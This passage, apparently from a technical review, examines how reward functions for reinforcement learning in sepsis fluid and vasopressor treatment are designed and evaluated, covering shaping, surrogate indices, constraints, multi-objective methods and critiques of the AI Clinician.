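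The gap between living and dying is 30 points, so a bonus of 1 makes reaching the target worth a 3.3 percentage point higher risk of death. Discounting gives the bonus more relative weight. If survival is rewarded 18 steps later, the threshold without dialysis falls from 1 to 0.83, and if it is rewarded 540 steps later, the threshold falls to 0.004.

Designers often give the bonus at every step, so it adds up. Suppose repeated boluses keep MAP on target for 80% of 18 steps instead of 50%, with the same later outcomes as before. That is 5.4 extra steps on target, so a bonus of 0.06 per step would be enough to favour the boluses. Xu and colleagues expect this kind of reward, such as a point whenever MAP is between 70 and 80, to cause reward hacking, in which a system collects points in ways its designer didn't intend.

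A more basic objection is that the bonus counts any survival benefit of higher pressure twice, since the 20% and 21% already include it. If MAP matters only because it affects survival and organ function, and the final reward covers both, the correct weight for the bonus is zero.

Designers add the bonus anyway because deaths are hard to learn from. With 2,000 patients in each group and no confounding, the standard error would be about 1.4 percentage points for the difference in reaching the MAP target and 1.3 points for the difference in deaths. The 30-point effect on reaching the target would be easy to detect, while the estimated effect on deaths would have the wrong sign about one time in five. A system that learns from both will tend to follow the bonus because it can estimate that part of the reward well.

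### Kidney outcomes in patients who die

A dialysis penalty of 15 gives a healthy survivor 15 points, a survivor on dialysis 0 and a patient who dies −15, so a designer who chooses it is treating dependence on dialysis as halfway between good health and death. MAKE90 treats dialysis and death as equally bad, which corresponds to a penalty of 30. The invented patient's risk of a bad outcome would then be 27% with the bolus and 24% without it, and the threshold for b would rise to 3. With a penalty above 30, death would score higher than survival on dialysis, and few people would want a system to learn from such a reward function.

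Creatinine and SOFA are harder to use as final rewards, because a patient who dies has no creatinine at 90 days. Park, Lu and Yang (2025) argue in *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death* that such values are undefined, not merely missing. About 15% of the sepsis patients in one widely used database died before the 48-hour measurement. Analysts often treat these patients as lost to follow-up and fill in their values using similar survivors, which in effect invents a kidney result for a dead patient.

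Leaving out patients who die is no better. In another invented example, a treatment lowers deaths from 30 to 20 per 100 patients, and five of the ten people it saves end up on dialysis.

| Per 100 patients | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | 30 |
| Survivors on dialysis | 12 of 80 (15%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| Dialysis among the 70 who would survive either way | 7 (10%) | 7 (10%) |
| Death or dialysis | 32 | 37 |

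A reward based on survivors' kidney outcomes would penalize the treatment for keeping sicker people alive. Park, Lu and Yang instead estimate the outcome among always-survivors, the people who would live whichever treatment they got. In the example, the treatment doesn't change these people's kidney outcomes. This estimate correctly describes the effect on kidneys but doesn't count the ten lives the treatment saved.

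The method also depends on assumptions that are poorly suited to fluid treatment. Nobody can observe which patients are always-survivors, so the analysis assumes that doctors' recorded reasons fully explain their choices and that always-survivors resemble other survivors with the same history and treatment. It also assumes that treatment never kills someone who would have lived without it, which the results of FEAST make very hard to accept for boluses. Park, Lu and Yang applied the method to mechanical ventilation, with SOFA as the outcome, and also describe an alternative that adds a penalty for mortality under the policy. A penalty seems better for fluid because the reward then includes patients whose survival depends on the dose.

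Patients who leave intensive care are healthier than those who stay, so treating discharged patients as lost to follow-up would exaggerate the risk of death in the unit. *On Estimation and Cross-validation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Competing Risks* (2021) handles this by modelling ICU death and ICU discharge as competing events, only one of which can happen first. The same approach would work for dialysis dependence and death, but the designer of the reward function would still need to decide how heavily to penalise each.

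### Using MAP as a hint

Intermediate measurements can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a rough guess at how promising the state is, and adds this reward for each move from s to the next state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a better state earns points and slipping back loses them. Over a stay of n steps, from s₀ to sₙ, the discounted extras are

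[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

In the discounted sum over a stay, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, which leaves γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every stay, whether the patient lives or dies, the total is −Φ(s₀). Treatment can't change the state a patient starts in, so the potentials add the same amount to every policy's total reward and don't change which policy is best.

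For the invented patient, let Φ be 5 when MAP is on target and 0 when it isn't. If the bolus works, she gains 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 points at the first step. If her record ends one step later, she loses 5 points, which discounting reduces to 4.95. The gain and loss cancel, so withholding the bolus still scores higher by 0.3, or by 0.6 with the dialysis penalty, however large Φ is. The potential must be zero at the end because, if a patient could finish her stay with a potential of 5, the reward would again include a bonus for good blood pressure on the last day.

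*Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, explains that shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the differences between actions don't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, no other kind of addition is guaranteed to preserve the best policies without further assumptions about the decision problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

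Klassen (2016) describes a well-known failure in lecture slides on the theorem. A program learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in circles because it earned points for moving towards the goal and lost none for moving away. Similarly, a system that earned points for every rise in MAP but lost none for a fall could repeatedly let the pressure drop and then correct it.

The potential Φ acts as an initial guess of value. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner that has no shaping rewards but starts with Φ added to its value estimates. With enough data, the final outcomes override a bad guess, but they may not when the data are a few thousand confounded records and the algorithm is approximate. A designer should therefore still check whether changing Φ changes the learned policy.

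Shaping also can't repair a bad final reward. Xu and colleagues make this point and conclude that mortality is too crude to define good treatment. They therefore drop survival from the reward and use the change in potential as the main reward, minus a cost for each dose:

R = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t) − λC(a)

Here Φ is high when the patient's measurements are near normal and shrinks as the stay goes on, C(a) is the cost of treatment a, and λ is the weight on that cost. They say that the shrinking potential forces a system to stabilise patients early. But the middle terms cancel here too, and with no survival reward left, the total depends only on the first and last measurements, the time the stay ends, and the doses. If Φ has shrunk to almost nothing by then, the best policy under this reward is to treat as little as possible. An imperfect algorithm may never find that policy, but a designer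 shouldn't rely on this.

### Predicting the late outcome from early measurements

Shaping needs a final outcome to protect, and many databases don't have kidney function at 90 days. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, offer a way to predict one. Suppose a trial of two fluid strategies followed patients for only three days, while a registry followed other patients for 90 days without recording their fluid treatment. The surrogate index is the average late outcome among registry patients with the same early measurements and background:

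μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The index is the late outcome predicted from early measurements and the patient's characteristics before treatment. The difference in the average index between the trial's groups estimates the treatment's effect on the late outcome. In a linear model, this estimate is the sum of the effects on each early measurement, each multiplied by its regression coefficient, so the designer doesn't have to guess how much mean arterial pressure should count relative to lactate.

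The method needs three assumptions:

- Treatment in the trial doesn't depend on anything unmeasured that also affects the outcome. Randomisation takes care of this.
- The early measurements capture the treatment's whole effect on the late outcome, which is Prentice's criterion.
- Patients with the same early measurements and background have the same prospects in the trial as in the registry.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job training experiment in four California counties. They hid the long-term results for Riverside and predicted them from data on the other three counties. Six quarters of early results were enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the long-term data. This is encouraging, but early employment is much more similar to later employment than a MAP of 67 is to working kidneys three months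 later.

An index based on MAP alone can rank a harmful treatment above no treatment, an instance of the surrogate paradox. In the invented bolus example, suppose 16% of untreated patients die if they reach the target MAP and 24% if they don't, which gives the 20% mortality without a bolus. The index predicts 0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 24% = 17.6% mortality with the bolus, but the true figure is 21%. It would therefore show the bolus lowering mortality by 2.4 percentage points, when the bolus raises it by 1 point.

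Adding fluid balance, lactate and creatinine to the index should help, because a wider set of measurements is more likely to detect the harm, but the index may still fail. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that hidden causes shared by the early and late outcomes can bias the index even when the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measurements. For example, frailty could both lower a patient's MAP and cause her death, and the index would then overestimate the benefit of raising MAP. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) tries to correct for hidden causes by using other measurements as proxies for them, but good proxies still have to be found.

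A policy can also undermine the third assumption. If most registry patients reached a MAP of 65 because they were recovering, but the new policy gets patients there with large doses of norepinephrine, a MAP of 65 no longer indicates the same prognosis.

An index can still be much better than a single raw measurement. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of choosing which customers should receive an offer when the goal was revenue over 18 months. A policy trained on a surrogate index did detectably better than existing practice, but one trained on one to six months of revenue did not. The setting was commercial and the company could run experiments, so the result is only weak evidence for medicine.

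Patients who die in the first three days have no day-three measurements, but their outcome is known. The developer should enter that outcome directly rather than drop these patients, because dropping them will make a treatment that kills people early look good. If the real 90-day outcome is available for some patients, the index may be most useful as a potential Φ, since errors in a potential don't change which policy is best.

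### Limits on fluid and blood pressure

A designer who can't decide how many points a litre of fluid should cost might prefer to set a limit. In a constrained Markov decision process, the system looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost C stays within a limit d. Many algorithms do this by maximising

E[G] − λ(E[C] − d)

and adjusting λ until the policy respects the limit. So the problem still contains a weight, but the algorithm finds it.

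Suppose the designer requires that at least 70% of patients like the invented one reach the target MAP. Without boluses 50% reach it, and with boluses for everyone 80% do, so the best policy is to give boluses to two thirds of them. This corresponds to a λ of 1, or 2 with the dialysis penalty, which are the same thresholds as before. The requirement is equivalent to a bonus for reaching the target, and it commits the designer to accepting some extra deaths without stating how much weight each death gets.

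In practice, many of the limits are themselves set on short-term measurements. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a safety penalty at each step for a MAP above 85, high lactate, low blood oxygen and urine output below 0.5 ml/kg per hour. Penalising a high MAP should discourage the vasopressor overdoses that Gottesman and colleagues feared. But when the woman with pneumonia passes 25 ml an hour at three in the afternoon, the formula gives a penalty of 1.5 × (0.5 − 0.357) ÷ 0.5 = 0.43 points. A bolus that raised her output to 35 ml an hour would remove this penalty, and none of the four terms measures the fluid left in her body. A system trained to keep the penalty low could therefore give boluses that have little support from the trial of fluid for oliguria.

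*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) combines a lactate limit of 8.5 mmol/l with a reward based on SOFA and an extra penalty for vasopressors. SOFA already counts vasopressors, so the reward penalizes them twice and does not penalize fluid. The system could therefore favor fluid whenever either treatment would raise blood pressure.

Limits on doses are more direct, though no easier to set. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) tries a limit of 2,000 ml of fluid and 1 μg/kg per minute of vasopressor, then describes its flaws. The penalty for exceeding the fluid limit is the same at 3,000 ml as just above 2,000 ml, and the limits are the same for every patient, even one who can't tolerate the drug. Each of the woman's 500 ml boluses would be well below the fluid limit. The paper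 instead infers limits from recorded treatment, but if doctors routinely give too much fluid, the inferred limit will probably allow it.

Another kind of limit keeps a system close to what doctors have tried. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025), which uses 18,923 intensive care stays, adds a "guardian" against treatments and patient states that the records hardly cover. This is a sensible precaution against extrapolating far beyond the data, but it doesn't protect against mistakes that doctors made often, because the records cover those well.

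A minimum MAP of about 60 to 65 mmHg has the best support from trials of all these limits. If MAP fell below that, the system would have to act or call a doctor. Any fluid maximum has to depend on the patient's condition and on how much fluid she has already had.

Any limit on a running total of penalty points also needs a rule for deaths. At 0.43 points a step, persistent low urine output adds 7.7 points over 18 steps, but only 2.6 if the patient dies after six. A policy can therefore meet its safety limit through early deaths, unless the penalty for death is at least as large as the most the patient could have accumulated over the rest of the stay.

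### Keeping the outcomes separate

Every method so far produces a single number to maximise. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012), in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, argue that data alone can't determine what that number should be, because it depends on what the decision-makers want. They compute the best policy for every possible set of weights on the rewards at once. The doctor and patient can then see the range of weights that would make each treatment the best choice.

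One example uses data from a large trial of drugs for schizophrenia, with separate scores for symptoms, body weight and quality of life. For patients whose first drug hadn't controlled their symptoms, clozapine came out best unless they cared a great deal about avoiding weight gain. A patient can use this result without putting a number on her preferences. For patients who had stopped their first drug because of side effects, quetiapine was never the best choice, whatever the relative importance of symptoms and body weight. Because the trial assigned drugs at random, these comparisons are far more trustworthy than similar ones from intensive care records would be.

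The thresholds of 1 and 2 for the invented patient are a small example of this, and they also show why the choice of outcomes matters. The bolus is best for someone who values MAP enough, provided MAP is on the list of outcomes. If the list contains only survival and dialysis, no weighting can justify the bolus, because it is worse on both. By contrast, a higher MAP target in chronic hypertension may be a real trade-off between dialysis and deaths.

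A weighted sum can exclude a reasonable compromise between outcomes, whatever the weights. Lizotte and Laber (2016), in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, illustrate this with four treatments scored on two outcomes: (1, 9), (9, 1), (4.9, 4.9) and (4.6, 4.6). The third is a reasonable compromise, but no weighting selects it. If the weights add up to 1, it always scores 4.9, while the first two both score 5 under equal weights and one of them scores more under unequal weights. Lizotte and Laber instead discard a treatment only if another is at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one, a rule known as Pareto dominance. This rule keeps the third treatment and discards the fourth.

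That rule keeps the compromise and removes the fourth treatment. Lizotte and Laber's method would sometimes keep the fourth too, since a difference of 0.3 may be too small to matter to a patient who is allergic to the alternative. It also lets people change their minds between decisions, while the earlier method assumes the same weights throughout. This could matter in intensive care, where a family may accept dialysis in the first week and feel differently in the fifth.

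Letting the user decide how to weigh outcomes produces a longer list of options and no clear recommendation, which is awkward for a clinician on a night shift. The estimates may also be too imprecise to support a choice. Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, trained models that let the user choose how to weigh mortality against length of stay. For the model they favour, the confidence interval around the estimated value was 0.015 wide when only length of stay counted and 0.62 wide when only mortality did, with an estimate of about 0.91 in both cases. It is therefore hard to say with much confidence how good the policy is when the user prioritises survival.

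Even when outcomes are scored separately, death can improve some of the scores. It shortens a patient's stay and prevents dependence on dialysis, so a policy that let more patients die could score well on both measures. Survival has to be one of the outcomes, and the designer has to either assign patients who die a value on the others, such as the longest possible stay, or define those outcomes jointly with survival.

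### Who should set the weights

The weights on death, dialysis and disability should come from patients, who can reasonably say how bad they think dialysis would be compared with death. Clinicians and statisticians should supply the estimates that connect treatment to those outcomes. Neither a patient nor her doctor can say how many points a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg is worth, because that depends on how pressure affects survival and the kidneys, which trials have to establish. Treating that effect as a preference too is probably the most common mistake in these designs.

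Most patients in septic shock are too ill to be asked about their preferences, so the weights would have to come from relatives, survivors or surveys done in advance. These sources will disagree. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, a simulation study, models conflicting preferences of patients and healthcare providers, and notes that earlier methods for trading quality of life against survival consider only the patient's preferences. A hospital may also legitimately want to shorten stays, but that aim belongs in a separate term that patients and doctors can see, not in a score meant to measure health.

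Developers currently make most of these choices themselves. Xu and colleagues describe the selection of measurements and weights in existing rewards as largely ad hoc. In *Reward the Reward Designer*, Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup call for researchers to publish and benchmark reward designs as contributions in their own right. It would help if researchers published the thresholds along with the code, because a doctor who has never trained a model can judge whether reaching a target MAP is worth a 3.3 percentage point higher risk of death.

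## Retrospective studies that reward survival

A designer who can't decide how to weigh blood pressure against death can leave blood pressure out of the reward. Researchers at Imperial College London and their collaborators did this in the AI Clinician, a system they published in 2018. They rewarded survival alone to avoid "targeting short-term resuscitation goals". Many later studies of learned sepsis treatment reuse their design, and several have found problems with it.

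### How the AI Clinician learned its policy

The developers trained the system on 17,083 admissions of adults with sepsis in MIMIC-III, the records of a Boston teaching hospital. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units, from the eRI database. For each patient, they took 48 variables over up to 72 hours and divided the record into four-hour steps. A clustering algorithm grouped steps with similar measurements into 750 states. Fluid and vasopressor doses each had five levels, giving 25 combinations.

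The developers estimated the transition probabilities by counting how often patients moved from one state to another after each treatment, and discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times. Each record ended with a reward of +100 if the patient was alive at 90 days and −100 if not, and the discount factor γ was 0.99. The test database had no 90-day outcomes, so the developers used deaths in hospital instead. The algorithm started from a random policy, estimated how good each treatment was in each state, switched to the better ones, and repeated this until no switch improved the policy.

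The developers also left out patients whose doctors seemed to be no longer aiming at survival. These patients had died within 24 hours of the end of the record, and their vasopressors had stopped by then. A system that learned from their treatment could draw the wrong lesson about stopping vasopressors.

The finished policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. In the test database, patients were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised this to 30%. Most of the recommended doses were low, according to the developers' reply to their critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019).

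The median estimated value was 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the doctors. If survival earns 100 and death earns −100, a mortality of m gives a value of 100 − 200m, ignoring discounting. The two values correspond to mortality of about 8% and 22%, a difference of 14 percentage points. When the three large adult fluid trials are combined, the interval for the difference in mortality extends only two or three percentage points either side of zero. Either choosing doses for each patient individually has a very large effect, or the estimate is badly wrong.

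### Importance sampling and the shrinking sample

The estimate comes from importance sampling, a form of off-policy evaluation that reweights the patients on record. Suppose doctors treated 1,000 similar patients and decided twice for each whether to give a bolus, choosing at random to give it 80% of the time. We want to know how many patients would die if doctors never gave one.

| Treatment received | Patients | Weight of each |
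|---|---|---|
| Bolus both times | 640 | 0 |
| Bolus once | 320 | 0 |
| No bolus either time | 40 | 25 |

Only 40 patients received the treatment the new policy recommends. Doctors withheld a bolus with probability 0.2 at each of the two steps, so each of these patients gets a weight of 1/0.2 × 1/0.2 = 25, and together they represent all 1,000 patients. If eight of the 40 die, the estimated mortality is 20%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Three more deaths among them would raise the estimate to 27.5%.

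In general, the weight of a patient's record is the product, over all its steps, of

(probability of the recorded treatment under the new policy) ÷ (probability of it under the doctors' policy)

and the estimated value is the weighted average of the returns. With enough patients this gives the right answer, provided that the states contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome.

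There are rarely enough patients whose treatment matches the policy being evaluated. In the earlier sepsis example, an average of only 25 of the 3,855 MIMIC-III patients had a weight above zero, according to Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Even if all 25 counted equally, an estimated mortality of 20% would have a standard error of 8 percentage points. Their records were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

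The AI Clinician's developers avoided zero weights by evaluating a softened policy, which follows the recommendation 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% over the remaining 24 treatments. But a single disagreement between the doctor and the recommendation makes the numerator of a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller, so patients whose doctors departed from the policy still contribute almost nothing to the estimate.

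They also built 500 versions of the system and kept the one with the best lower confidence bound. Picking the best of 500 noisy scores favours lucky versions, though testing the winner on a separate database guards against this. In a less reassuring check, they kept the policy fixed and re-estimated the doctors' behaviour 500 times, and the policy was clearly better in only 66.4% of cases.

Further evidence for the AI Clinician was that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for their own policy and found the same pattern. They found it again for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Most of the possible recommendations were very small compared with the largest doses that doctors gave, so the graph mainly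 shows that patients who received a lot of treatment were more likely to die.

### Why giving nothing can look best

In the AI Clinician's own results, a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors usually scored higher than the doctors. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, took this as a sign of a flaw in the model or in its developers' evaluation of it.

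Komorowski and colleagues replied that the score for giving nothing comes from patients who received neither drug, who were the healthiest. They argued that the same bias had not affected the AI Clinician, because otherwise it would mostly have recommended no treatment.

Their explanation of the high score is probably right, and Gottesman and colleagues explain a similar result the same way. But it doesn't show that the AI Clinician's score is reliable. Learning a policy and scoring it are separate steps, so a policy that recommends plenty of vasopressor can still get too high a score. Importance sampling should correct for severity by comparing patients in the same state. If it fails to do so for one policy, because the states mix mild and severe illness or because hardly any very ill patients went untreated, it may also fail for another.

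Mixed states can also distort the policy itself. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, trained a system on 21,189 intensive care stays, with a reward of +1 for discharge and −1 for death. They found a bias against intervention. When patients with mild and severe illness share a state, those who received little treatment are mostly the milder cases, and most of them survive. The algorithm then recommends little treatment for everyone in that state. This is confounding by indication on a small scale. A survival reward is vulnerable to it because severity strongly affects survival, but the same would happen with kidney function or any other outcome that is worse in sicker patients.

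To reduce the bias, the researchers defined 200 states using combinations of measurements closely related to both treatment and outcome. Under the earlier definitions, doctors had given patients in shock much more vasopressor than other patients in the same state, so they must have been using information that the states lacked. The new definitions made this gap much smaller, though some confounding remained.

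For patients in septic shock, the resulting policy chose the largest fluid volumes more often than doctors did and the highest vasopressor doses less often. This is roughly the opposite of the AI Clinician's advice, even though both systems learned from the same hospital's records with rewards for survival. The comparison is inexact because the AI Clinician's averages cover all patients with sepsis, but it suggests that rewarding survival doesn't in itself lead to less fluid, and that the advice depends heavily on how the designers define the states.

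### Rare treatments and early discharges

A survival reward can also lead to too much treatment. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and looked for recommended treatments that doctors had seldom given. In one state where most measurements were close to normal, doctors usually gave about 30 ml of fluid over four hours, enough to keep a drip open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 ml and a moderate dose of vasopressor.

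That recommendation was based on six patients, all of whom had survived. Of the 161 who received the usual treatment, 13 (8%) had died. If the true risk was 8% with either treatment, all six patients would survive about 60% of the time, so their survival is very weak evidence for the drug.

The problem also occurred in other states. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states in which doctors had least often chosen the recommended treatment. Doctors usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of them, yet the policy recommended one in 87. These states made up about a quarter of the training data. Some of the AI Clinician's preference for vasopressors may therefore come from small samples. Komorowski and colleagues had defended the system by showing that doctors chose the recommended treatment at least 5% of the time in more than two thirds of states, which leaves nearly a third where doctors chose it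 less often.

Small samples can push a policy in either direction. Gottesman and colleagues found that their own policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Nearly all such patients had received intensive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment, which doctors had hardly ever tried, looked better.

Attaching the 90-day outcome to the end of a cut-off record also made the model overestimate how often stays end early. Many patients were still in intensive care when their records stopped after 20 steps, but the model treated this as the end of their stay. When Ji and colleagues simulated patients under the learned policy, 52.8% of survivors were discharged while still on a vasopressor, compared with 4.9% in the real data. Doctors normally wean patients off the drug and monitor them before discharge.

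The developers had reported that the model fitted well, with a simulated mortality of 22.47% against 22.5% in the data and an average length of 14.51 steps against 14.42. Ji and colleagues show, however, that the simulated lengths were distributed quite differently from those in the data.

One of the reviewed patients had lung cancer. He and his family chose comfort care 12 days after his record ended, and he died soon afterwards. In every simulation, the model predicted that he would survive with little fluid or vasopressor. The developers' rule for excluding patients whose treatment was withdrawn couldn't catch a decision made so long after the record ended. A death like his assigns a reward of −100 to the doses he received in the first days, although those doses had little to do with it.

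### Whether blood pressure should count as well

Jeter and colleagues also objected to the reward. They argued that without a reward for adequate blood pressure, the system can't learn how MAP relates to the vasopressor dose and may give vasopressors to patients whose pressure is normal. They trained their own version on 5,366 patients and showed one patient whose MAP stayed below 65 mmHg for many hours while the policy recommended no treatment.

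The example is weak evidence about the AI Clinician. Jeter and colleagues used a different model with one-hour time steps, included only patients who had received both drugs, and presented only one patient. Komorowski and colleagues point out that the patient's doctors had themselves accepted a MAP of about 50 for more than ten hours, which suggests unusual circumstances.

The argument about learning also seems mistaken, at least for this kind of system. The AI Clinician estimates how patients respond to a drug by counting transitions between states, without using the reward. Rewarding MAP would change which responses the policy favours but wouldn't add information about how the drug works.

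The four-hour steps are a more convincing explanation for strange advice. Within one step, a patient's MAP can fall, a clinician can give a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The record may then show a normal average pressure and a vasopressor, and the system could learn that the drug suits patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues accept that four hours is coarse and describe it as a compromise with the available data.

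Defenders of the survival reward argue that improving short-term measurements can worsen survival, and that survival at 90 days is what matters to patients. The trials they cite only partly support this, since neither SEPSISPAM nor CHEST found a clear difference in deaths. The later results of OPTPRESS fit their argument better. None of these results show that blood pressure is unimportant. If very low pressure kills patients, a survival reward already includes that harm, but the harm is hard to estimate from records in which doctors nearly always treated very low pressure.

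### Re-evaluations with other methods and newer data

Later studies have mostly cast doubt on the original estimate. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis records from MIMIC-III, varying the algorithm, the reward and the evaluation method. The ranking of algorithms changed with these choices, and in some cases random doses scored better than a learned policy. To tie the outcome more closely to the treatment, they rewarded survival to hospital discharge instead of survival at 90 days. This choice removes some noise but misses deaths soon after discharge.

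Researchers have also repeated the exercise on MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database, with the same reward of plus or minus 100. A policy learned by a method like the AI Clinician's scored higher than the doctors under weighted importance sampling but lower under fitted Q-evaluation, which models the return a policy would earn from each state. A more complex neural network roughly matched the doctors. The first policy's apparent benefit is unreliable because it depends on the evaluation method, though fitted Q-evaluation can't settle the question either, since it uses the same confounded records.

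*Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a policy that can choose from a continuous range of doses and reports significantly better survival on MIMIC-IV. This improvement is also an estimate from past records, since no patient received the policy's doses.

A policy may also do worse on patients unlike those it learned from. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) tested two systems on MIMIC-IV without retraining them. One relied heavily on correlations with doctors' past treatments and the other on changes in the patient's physiology. The first had already done worse on the robustness test, and the gap widened on MIMIC-IV. Doctors' habits differ between hospitals and change over time, so a policy that has learned those habits may not transfer well.

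### Learned advice and the fluid trials

Komorowski and colleagues cited two early trials in support of the AI Clinician's advice. In a small first version of CLASSIC, the outcomes that mattered to patients all pointed towards a benefit from less fluid. In the other trial, earlier norepinephrine controlled shock more often, but shock control is the kind of short-term measure that Komorowski and colleagues distrust. Larger trials have since shifted treatment in roughly the direction the AI Clinician recommends, but none of the three (the full CLASSIC trial, CLOVERS and ARISE FLUIDS) found that this saved lives.

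This counts against the idea that most adults with septic shock would do better with less fluid and more vasopressor. It doesn't refute the AI Clinician, because a trial gives everyone in a group roughly the same strategy, while the policy varies treatment by patient. Suppose restriction lowers the risk of death by 5 percentage points in half of patients and raises it by 5 points in the other half. A trial would find no difference. A policy that gave every patient the better strategy would lower overall mortality by 2.5 points compared with either strategy alone. If it sorted only 70% of patients correctly, the reduction would be 1 point.

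A gain of 14 points is much harder to reconcile with the trials. Even if a policy perfectly sorted patients by whether restriction helps or harms them, restriction would have to lower the risk of death by 28 points in one half and raise it by 28 points in the other. Effects that large would probably have shown up in the ARISE FLUIDS subgroups if they varied with any of the characteristics examined there. Doctors also already adjust doses to the patient, which leaves less for a policy to gain.

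The advice would also need to be reliable for each patient, but the evidence is discouraging. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same records into 100 states several times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies agreed with the original on 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. The dose recommended for the woman with pneumonia may therefore depend on a random number, which makes it hard to call the dose tailored to her.

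The trials also covered different patients from the policy. They enrolled adults with septic shock or low blood pressure, while the AI Clinician learned from everyone with sepsis, only about a third of whom ever received a vasopressor. Komorowski and colleagues say the advice to use low doses more widely applies at any severity, not only in shock. None of the three trials tested vasopressors in patients with normal pressure. Doctors may reasonably disagree about when to start the drug as pressure falls, but that is a weak argument for giving it to patients whose pressure hasn't fallen.

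### Survivors with damaged kidneys

Komorowski and colleagues also claim that clinicians often use too much fluid to improve blood pressure and urine output, and that this may impair long-term organ function and survival. The AI Clinician can't be used to test the claim about organ function, because a survivor earns +100 whether she goes home healthy or needs dialysis three times a week. Suppose 80% of patients survive under each of two policies, but 2% of the survivors depend on dialysis under one and 10% under the other. Ignoring discounting, both policies score 60.

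The system's variables include creatinine, but it affects the policy only as a predictor of death. The policy might still protect the kidneys if the treatments that improve survival also spare them, but that isn't guaranteed. In SEPSISPAM, a higher blood pressure target reduced the use of dialysis among patients with chronic hypertension without changing mortality, so a system rewarded only for survival would earn no extra reward for choosing that target.

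## Retrospective studies that compare reward functions

Many developers add rewards for short-term measurements to a reward for survival, because the measurements describe a patient's condition more fully and are easier to learn from than deaths. In the two studies that changed the reward in this way and reported the effect on fluid, the system recommended less fluid. If doctors give boluses because they watch blood pressure and urine output, a system rewarded for such numbers might have been expected to recommend more.

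### The SOFA and lactate reward

One widely reused design comes from Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. They trained a neural network on 17,898 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, with four-hour steps and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Survival earned 15 points and death cost 15. Each earlier step earned

r = −0.025 × [1 if SOFA is unchanged and above zero] − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

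Raghu and colleagues applied tanh to changes in lactate so that one large swing couldn't outweigh the final outcome. Tanh leaves small changes almost as they are and keeps large ones between −1 and 1.

The formula mostly rewards falls in lactate. A fall of 1 mmol/l adds 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52 points, about as much as a 12-point fall in SOFA, which is half the SOFA scale.

The cap also means that a policy can earn a net reward when lactate rises quickly and then falls slowly back to where it started. Suppose lactate rises by 4 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four. The policy loses 2.0 points for the rise and earns 6.1 for the falls, a net gain of about 4.1 points. Since survival and death are 30 points apart, this gain is worth as much as a 14 percentage point reduction in the risk of death.

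A system could hardly produce such a cycle at will, but the same arithmetic applies to an ordinary recovery. A fall in lactate from 6 to 2 scores 2.0 points if it happens in one step and 6.1 if it takes four, so the reward favours slow recovery over fast. Without tanh, and ignoring discounting, the intermediate lactate values would cancel, as in potential-based shaping, and only the first and last would count.

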